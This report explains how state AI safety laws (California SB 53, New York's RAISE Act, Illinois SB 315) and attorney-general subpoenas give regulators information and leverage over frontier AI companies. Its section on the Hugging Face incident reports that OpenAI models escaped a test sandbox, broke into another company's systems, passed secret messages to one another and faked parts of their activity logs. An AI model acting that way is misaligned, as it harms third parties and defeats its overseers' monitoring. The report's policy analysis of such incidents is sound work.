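# How Outside Regulators Gain Information and Leverage over the Insiders of Private AI Companies

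## What private AI companies can keep from outsiders

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. AI safety laws define these companies as frontier developers based on the computing power they use and, for some duties, their revenue. A small group of people in each company decides what to build, who may use it and what to tell the public. Outsiders, including state law officers, European officials and campaigners, have various powers over those decisions. Legislators wrote many of these powers long before anyone trained a large AI model. Whether a power works depends on what the outsider knows and can make the company do.

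### Insiders and their decisions

"Insider" here means a founder, executive, director or controlling investor who takes part in a company's decisions and sees its internal information. Anthropic's insiders include its seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through one special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Investing in a company does not by itself make someone an insider. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so any influence they have must come mainly through their business dealings with the company. If Transformer's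 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* is right that OpenAI's directors largely defer to its chief executive, Sam Altman, he has more influence than his one board seat would suggest.

Insiders decide when to start training a model, how much computing power to spend on it, when employees may begin using it in their own work, and later whether customers get it at all. They set the safety budget, which is how many staff and how much computing power go to testing and monitoring instead of the next product. They can change the company's legal structure, and they choose how much of all this to disclose. Some of these choices look minor from outside, such as how long to test a model before staff can use it widely. Anthropic chose to set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its developers intend) before wide internal use,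 as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

"Private" here means privately run, and some of these companies now have publicly traded shares. OpenAI does not. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because the moment was "ill-advised" given the safety work ahead. The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that Anthropic (2026) put at about $93.5 billion. Listed companies have disclosure duties that unlisted companies mostly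 avoid, but a listing does not necessarily shift control. The shares the public buys in Anthropic can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many are sold, and the company warned buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

### Nonprofits, corporations and public benefit corporations

The legal form of a company settles whom its directors must serve, and so which outsiders may complain when they do not.

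A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money but cannot pay profits to founders or investors, and its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. An ordinary corporation belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors. The directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. In practice, this mostly means looking after the value of the shares.

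A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must consider other interests too. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This requirement does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board could say it had balanced them whether it released a profitable model or delayed it for safety reasons.

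OpenAI has combined these forms. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019, which is now a PBC called OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC and owns a large stake in it. Accounts differ on how complete this control is. Delaware's attorney general announced that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain, a public-interest group that has followed the restructuring, says that only the nonprofit can appoint them but that others can also remove them. Transformer pointed out that the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring, so in practice the directors were largely supervising themselves.

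### Five kinds of hidden information

What stays inside a frontier developer falls into five kinds, and different people hold each.

| Kind | Examples | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores of unreleased models; sudden jumps in skills such as hacking; the share of computing power that goes to internal models | Researchers who train and test the models, and the executives they brief |
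| Incidents | Models that cheat on tasks or try to copy themselves out of the company's systems; thefts and break-ins | Security and monitoring teams, then executives and lawyers |
| Internal deployment | The tasks models do for staff; how long they run without human steering; how many of their changes a person reviews | Engineers and research managers |
| Governance | Board minutes; banned uses of internal models; who may overrule a safety objection | Directors, senior executives and company lawyers |
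| Finances | Revenue, cash, long-term commitments to buy computing | Finance staff, directors and some large investors |

Few people inside a private AI company have all the relevant information. An engineer may watch a model misbehave and never learn whether the board heard about it, while a director may vote on a release after reading only a summary of the tests. An outsider who questions one of them gets a partial account, even if that person is honest.

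The hidden items in the finances row can be very large. The public learned from Anthropic's October filing that the company had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the same filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Both numbers matter for safety as well as for the share price, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments has a strong reason to keep releasing products.

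Charnock and colleagues describe several respectable reasons for companies to keep information private. Competitors can learn about a company's research strategy from news of a training run, months before a release. A rival that learns a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research may speed up its own research. A detailed description of the software that monitors internal models for bad behaviour would help an attacker, and perhaps a misaligned model, get around it. Avoiding embarrassment is a less respectable reason, but probably a common one. Disclosure rules can also leave less to disclose, because a company that must publish findings about its own practices may prefer not to examine them closely.

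Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. This would deal with most of the trade-secret problem. It does less to ensure honesty, since a developer could understate a risk that no one else can check. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can hold their written reports against them if the claims later prove false. That seems too optimistic, since a false report hurts a company only if someone finds out that it is false.

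In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most capable AI models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety and security practices and pre-release testing. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as the means of verification.

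### Why internal deployment leaves so few traces

When a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it without the company's help. Customers complain, researchers test it for weaknesses, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Internal deployment, a company's in-house use of its own models, produces almost none of this information, so outsiders mostly learn about an internal model when the company chooses to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) bases much of its analysis on this contrast.

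Part of the explanation is that an internal model may have no clear deployment date, because a company can move gradually from experimenting with it to relying on it every day. Engineers can also retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. A product gives outsiders something fairly stable to test, because it has a launch date and a version number, and customers would object if it changed every week. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, though no single adjustment looked big enough to report.

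The internal version may also differ from any version customers can examine. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. They may also let an internal model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An outsider who tests the public chatbot learns little about a system with those permissions, even if the underlying model is the same. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues reject the usual definition of internal deployment, which covers only models that nobody outside the developer can use. They count any model that does sensitive work inside the company, including work on its successors, even if the public can use it too.

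A regulator also normally has to establish that a company or system falls under the law before it can demand information. For an internal model, the regulator lacks the facts it would need to establish this, such as how much computing power went into training the model and what it can do.

Secrecy about internal models matters more because companies use them to build the next generation of models, so decisions that no outsider sees affect what the public gets later and how soon. Anthropic has volunteered some figures on its internal use of AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, and the company later reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview.

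Other dangerous industries have to disclose more to regulators. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before they begin testing. These industries must disclose this information even though they also have trade secrets. Outsiders therefore see little of what happens inside AI companies partly because of what legislators have chosen to require, and not only because of the technology.

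### Information and leverage

Several kinds of outsider try to get information despite these barriers. State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, enforce consumer protection law and supervise charities. Among federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission investigates deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Courts can force the parties to a lawsuit to hand over documents and can order a company to stop a practice. Public-interest groups publish, petition officials and sometimes sue, if a court accepts that they have standing (the right to bring that particular claim).

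These outsiders want information, meaning knowledge of what insiders know, and leverage, meaning the ability to make a decision costly, slow or impossible for insiders unless they change it. Outsiders frequently have one without the other, although people often speak of "oversight" as if the two came together.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has received a great deal of information from AI companies. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint study of the risks of internal deployment. METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR cannot fine anyone or halt a deployment. It can publish its findings and try to persuade companies, within the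 terms of the access they grant.

EU rules let officials request further documentation from AI developers, but a request has to name a company and a subject. Kwon and Casper argue that such powers go unused unless officials have some sign that a worrying internal system exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, has a more serious version of the same weakness. It would entitle the Department of Energy to a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But a company could still run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and the department would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the system.

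### When a penalty deters

The most familiar form of leverage is a fine, and a simple condition describes when a fine works. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator detects a violation and successfully punishes it, *F* the size of the penalty and *G* what the company gains by breaking the rule. The penalty deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose that skipping a required safety test lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $30 million, and that the fine for skipping it is $100 million. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the expected fine is $50 million, so the company does better to run the test. If the regulator catches only one in ten, the expected fine drops to $10 million and the company profits on average by skipping the test. The fine would then have to exceed $300 million to deter it. For a violation that takes place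 entirely inside the company, where the chance of detection might be one in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. If the law caps the fine at $20 million, the company comes out $10 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught.

This is why information matters to a regulator who already has the power to punish. Raising *p* from 10% to 40% has the same effect as quadrupling the fine. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion. They call credible consequences necessary for every other kind of oversight to work, and note that enforcement depends on knowing that a violation happened.

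The condition also assumes that whoever gains from the early release pays the fine. Suppose the release earns an executive a $2 million bonus, and the company pays the fine. Her own expected loss may be close to zero whatever *p* is. One remedy Kwon and Casper list is personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do or how the company uses them, which would put some of *F* on the person making the choice.

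The power to delay or block a transaction gives an official leverage over a company. Suppose a company wants to restructure, and each month of delay costs it $200 million in postponed investment. An official who can hold up the deal for ten months can impose a cost of $2 billion without showing that anyone broke a rule, so the company should accept any conditions that cost it less than that. If the official would first have to win in court and has a one-in-four chance, the expected cost falls to $500 million, which still gives the official a lot of bargaining power. Detection matters little, because the company cannot complete a large restructuring in secret. The official can also use this leverage to get information, by asking for documents before agreeing to anything.

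Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was in this position when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Transformer reported that the terms she secured kept the Safety and Security Committee with the nonprofit and let it order measures as strong as halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Once a deal closes, however, the official has to enforce the company's promises and find out whether it is keeping them, so *p* matters again. After the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over what the company does.

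## Reports required by state AI safety laws

Three US states have passed laws that make AI companies report on the dangers of their most capable models. California passed its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Kwon and Casper saw the need for a tip-off as the main obstacle to using most powers over internal models. A regulator who receives regular reports can ask questions without a tip-off. But each company writes its own reports and makes the first judgement about whether an incident needs one.

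### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

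Under SB 53, a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they can be fined under the law. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report a serious incident, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

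- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a serious crime, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the abilities that would mark a model as dangerous, the safeguards the company would then apply, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise on each subject. Several companies had already published such documents voluntarily, but breaking a promise in one led to little beyond bad press. Now the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its promises, which also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

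A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer has to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. The report is required only when the company makes the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one, however capable it is.

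**Summaries of internal risk.** SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law does not specify how thorough an assessment must be, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that this rewards a company for assessing less.

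**Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

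The public cannot read any of these confidential reports because the legislature exempted them from California's public records law. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries of internal risk. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention the summaries of internal risk. From 2027, the office must also give the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

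### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law is the RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Arnold and Llerena point out that they define a critical safety incident identically. They differ mostly in deadlines, penalties and checks.

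| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
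| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Disclosure of large owners | No | Yes | Yes |

A privately held developer must give New York and Illinois the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so Anthropic will probably have fewer owners to report because it went public in November.

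New York's office also has more discretion than California's. Companies need its agreement to report on any schedule other than every three months, and it may share the internal summaries with other government bodies. Unlike California's office, it can also write rules that require further information after an incident.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the company must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on company premises and take no notes. After the audit, the company has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions. The audit covers the framework, the release reports and the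 internal summaries. It does not directly cover the separate duty to report incidents, but an auditor could find an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its framework.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under these laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, but California does not.

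### What a violation costs

All three laws penalize the company. None fines an executive who approves a false report, and none lets the state halt a release on safety grounds.

A $1 million fine is very small for the largest developers. A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in that much in just under eight minutes. It takes in $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in about 23 minutes. Even certain detection would not deter a company that stood to gain more than the maximum fine. The cap applies to each violation, so a long series of them could cost more, but SB 53 does not explain how to count violations that continue over time.

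An earlier California bill would have based penalties on a model's computing cost. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $500 million on computing for a model would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one.

If the attorney general learns enough to sue, a company may worry more about the lawsuit than about the fine, because a lawsuit would bring publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents.

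### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could hack with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models had no direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the hacking test.

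The sequence below combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with OpenAI's accounts, including *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Its own observation |
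| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | An internal service had a security problem | An outage the day before |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face, then law enforcement | Autonomous AI agents had broken in; nobody knew whose | Hugging Face's own detection |
| 16 July | The public | The same | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team | Its own models were responsible | An internal alert and the investigation that followed |
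| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The public | The models had also used a few accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The public | A fuller history, including the signs in late May | OpenAI, and a separate report by METR and Redwood Research |

The victim told the public about the incident before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company did so without a mandatory incident report under SB 53.

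A shorter deadline would have made little difference to what the public learned about the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July. If the clock had started on 20 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. But a duty to report forbidden internet access within 15 days would have produced a report on the late May signs by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in.

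Even then, someone would have had to recognise what the team had seen. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Under SB 53, the reporting period begins when the developer "discovers" an incident, but the law does not settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's. In New York and Illinois, it begins once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which should make it harder for a company to wait until senior staff have understood what happened.

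### Did the incident count?

SB 53 lists four types of critical safety incident, and the first three depend on actual harm.

*Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights* counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No one reported any injury, so this clause does not apply.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk* is a closer match because the models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list of catastrophic conduct. But the damage was far below the statute's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

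*Loss of control of a model* also requires death or bodily injury. This incident was arguably the clearest case of lost control that any developer had disclosed, but it does not qualify because nobody was hurt.

*Deception of the developer* requires no injury, but an incident must meet every part of the definition. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the OpenAI incident arguably qualified, though nobody outside the company knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case became stronger in late August, when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR had found agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs.

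The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as an exception for the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill in a closed environment, not to make the model deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

Finally, the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because nearly every advance in capability raises the risk somewhat, and a break-in with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass casualties. One could answer that models which escape and attack a stranger's systems have shown not only that they are more capable but also that they will use their capabilities without permission. The statute does not specify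 how much extra risk is enough.

California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That reading was defensible given what outsiders knew at the time, but the later evidence of faked logs makes it harder to defend. The office has since told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

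Arnold and Llerena object that the definition depends on facts that a report is supposed to provide. Without those facts, an official often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer or how much the risk has grown. They propose instead to require reports of surprising or revealing events before anyone is harmed, and to keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

Even a mandatory report would not have contained much. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. SB 53 requires none of this. OpenAI's voluntary public posts gave far more detail than the law would have required. But OpenAI chose what to include, and other companies may choose differently. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did. In September,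 Mission Local noted a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. No one can test whether its reporting rules would have worked better than SB 53's.

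### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

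The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits this definition. The signs in late May fit it less well, because agents that pass messages through their own developer's software have not yet threatened anyone else. A law with this definition might not cover those early signs.

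Some observers suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, as saying that the added costs could form a "moat" around established developers. Smaller companies would need more safety staff and monitoring tools, which OpenAI can more easily afford. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot afford such costs. Kimura still thought the protections might be necessary.

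Kimura's objection would be serious if the new duties were written to cover every frontier developer. It would be weaker if they covered only large frontier developers, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt and the burden would fall mostly on OpenAI's biggest rivals.

California does not appear to have made the change. The legislative session was in its final days when OpenAI asked for it, and The Next Web doubted there was time. In November, a detailed study of how to implement SB 53 still described fuller incident reporting as something California "will need" to ensure, and its summary mentioned no amendment.

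### Trust without much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by writers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere, defends the approach that California's expert report recommended in 2025. It argues that detailed rules may soon be wrong because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting for certainty leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the results, while government bodies check what they say.

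ARI, an AI policy group, had already criticized the second half of this bargain. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

ARI is right about the text of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, demand documents or order an audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to outside assessors, but the company could choose to use them rarely. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the same lack of access makes the ban hard to enforce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's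 privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The best reply is that the law is a first step. Ziosi and the other writers say this themselves, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Illinois's audits and New York's rulemaking power, both still untried, show that a state can add checks without abandoning the California model. Since the study, one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser on the study to OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the argument, but they do show that the companies and their regulators recruit from the same small pool of experts.

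### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override all three laws, because a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026.

The White House has continued trying to limit state AI laws. KPMG describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 aimed at "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, followed by recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. KPMG could not yet tell whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).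 The argument is strongest against a president acting alone, because a federal agency can sometimes override state law through regulation. The agency needs authority from Congress to do so, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

A House draft of 4 June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

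Preemption would not necessarily weaken the rules. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft called the Great American AI Act closely tracks the state laws on frameworks, release reports and incidents. LawAI, a legal research group, describes another section that would set up audits by independent organisations under a federal AI centre, which would be more verification than California has. But if Congress also copied the states' definition of a critical safety incident, a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported nationwide, and no state could close the gap while the preemption lasted.

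None of these efforts has yet overridden the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* judged federal legislation unlikely in the near term and said the three states had in effect created a national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, around the time the new Congress first meets.

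## Subpoenas and lawsuits under consumer protection law

California officials read the state's AI reporting rules as not covering the Hugging Face break-in. State attorneys general pursued it anyway under decades-old consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is usually deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is usually unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal law.

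Unlike SB 53, these laws also let an attorney general demand a company's documents before deciding whether to sue.

### How an investigative subpoena works

An investigative subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony before any lawsuit is filed. The official issuing it generally needs a reason to suspect a violation, but not proof of one. For example, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to OpenAI on 20 August 2026 under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and published it (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). "Duces tecum" means that it demands documents. OpenAI had until 14 September to respond.

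A company that receives a subpoena must keep anything that might be relevant. If OpenAI no longer has a document because someone destroyed it, Alabama wants that person's name, the date and the reason. OpenAI's duty to keep evidence probably began before the subpoena, when 15 attorneys general, including Marshall, sent Altman a letter on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter listed 11 categories of material to preserve and warned of "spoliation sanctions", the penalties a court can impose on a party that loses or destroys evidence. It could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

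The company then produces the documents. Alabama asks for every draft as well as the final version, and for data showing whose files each document came from, who received blind copies and when anyone last changed it. An investigator could then see who read a warning about a test, and whether someone softened it before it reached an executive. An employee must also swear that the search was thorough and that the company withheld nothing except legally privileged material. A false oath is a crime, so that employee has a strong reason not to leave anything out.

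Privilege mainly protects confidential legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's memo about the break-in but not the activity records of the agents that carried it out. OpenAI must list each document it withholds as privileged in a log, with the author, recipients, date and reason for the claim. Reports that lawyers commission after an incident are harder to classify, and companies often claim privilege over them.

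The two sides usually negotiate over scope. Alabama's second request covers all documents about the break-in or the tests that led to it, which could include an enormous volume of machine-generated logs. A company's lawyers typically offer policies and summaries first, then the files of a few named employees, searched with agreed keywords. The official gets some material sooner but may never see the files of employees who were not named.

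If the talks fail, the attorney general normally has to ask a court to order compliance. The company usually faces no immediate penalty for refusing the attorney general's demand, but it can be held in contempt if it defies the court. American courts tend to enforce these demands if the subject is within the official's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court set out that test in 1950, in a case about the FTC. OpenAI could also argue that Alabama's courts have no power over a company in San Francisco, and Marshall's lawyers might then need to ask a California court for help.

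Officials generally keep what they receive confidential, though the rules vary by state. California makes it a crime for an officer to disclose confidential business information obtained by subpoena, with exceptions that include testimony in court. The public therefore usually learns what was in the subpoenaed documents only if the official sues and describes them in the complaint.

### Which of Alabama's requests reach insiders

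Five of the 16 requests bear most directly on what people inside OpenAI did and knew.

| Request | What OpenAI must provide | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name of every employee, officer and agent involved in the break-in or the tests behind it | Who designed, approved and watched the tests |
| 4 | Everything about how OpenAI discovered the break-in | When executives knew |
| 8 | The name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing | Who objected |
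| 9 | All documents about those concerns | Who received the warnings and what they did |
| 14 | Policies for running tests safely, and any concerns that such policies were missing | Whether the company knew about gaps |

The others cover matters such as the safeguards in place, the unreleased model, the damage, and notes that agents apparently left for later versions of themselves.

Request 8 covers any model testing, not just the July incident, and sets no start date. Alabama also defines "identify" to include current contact details, so an investigator could call a researcher who objected to a test years ago and has since left the company. That person might quickly explain what the documents leave unclear.

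The same request makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics. Someone who raised a concern quietly with a manager may not want to be on it, and a vindictive manager could misuse it. The 15 attorneys general saw the risk of retaliation and demanded in their letter that OpenAI take no action against staff who report unlawful or harmful conduct. The letter could not add to any legal protection those employees already had.

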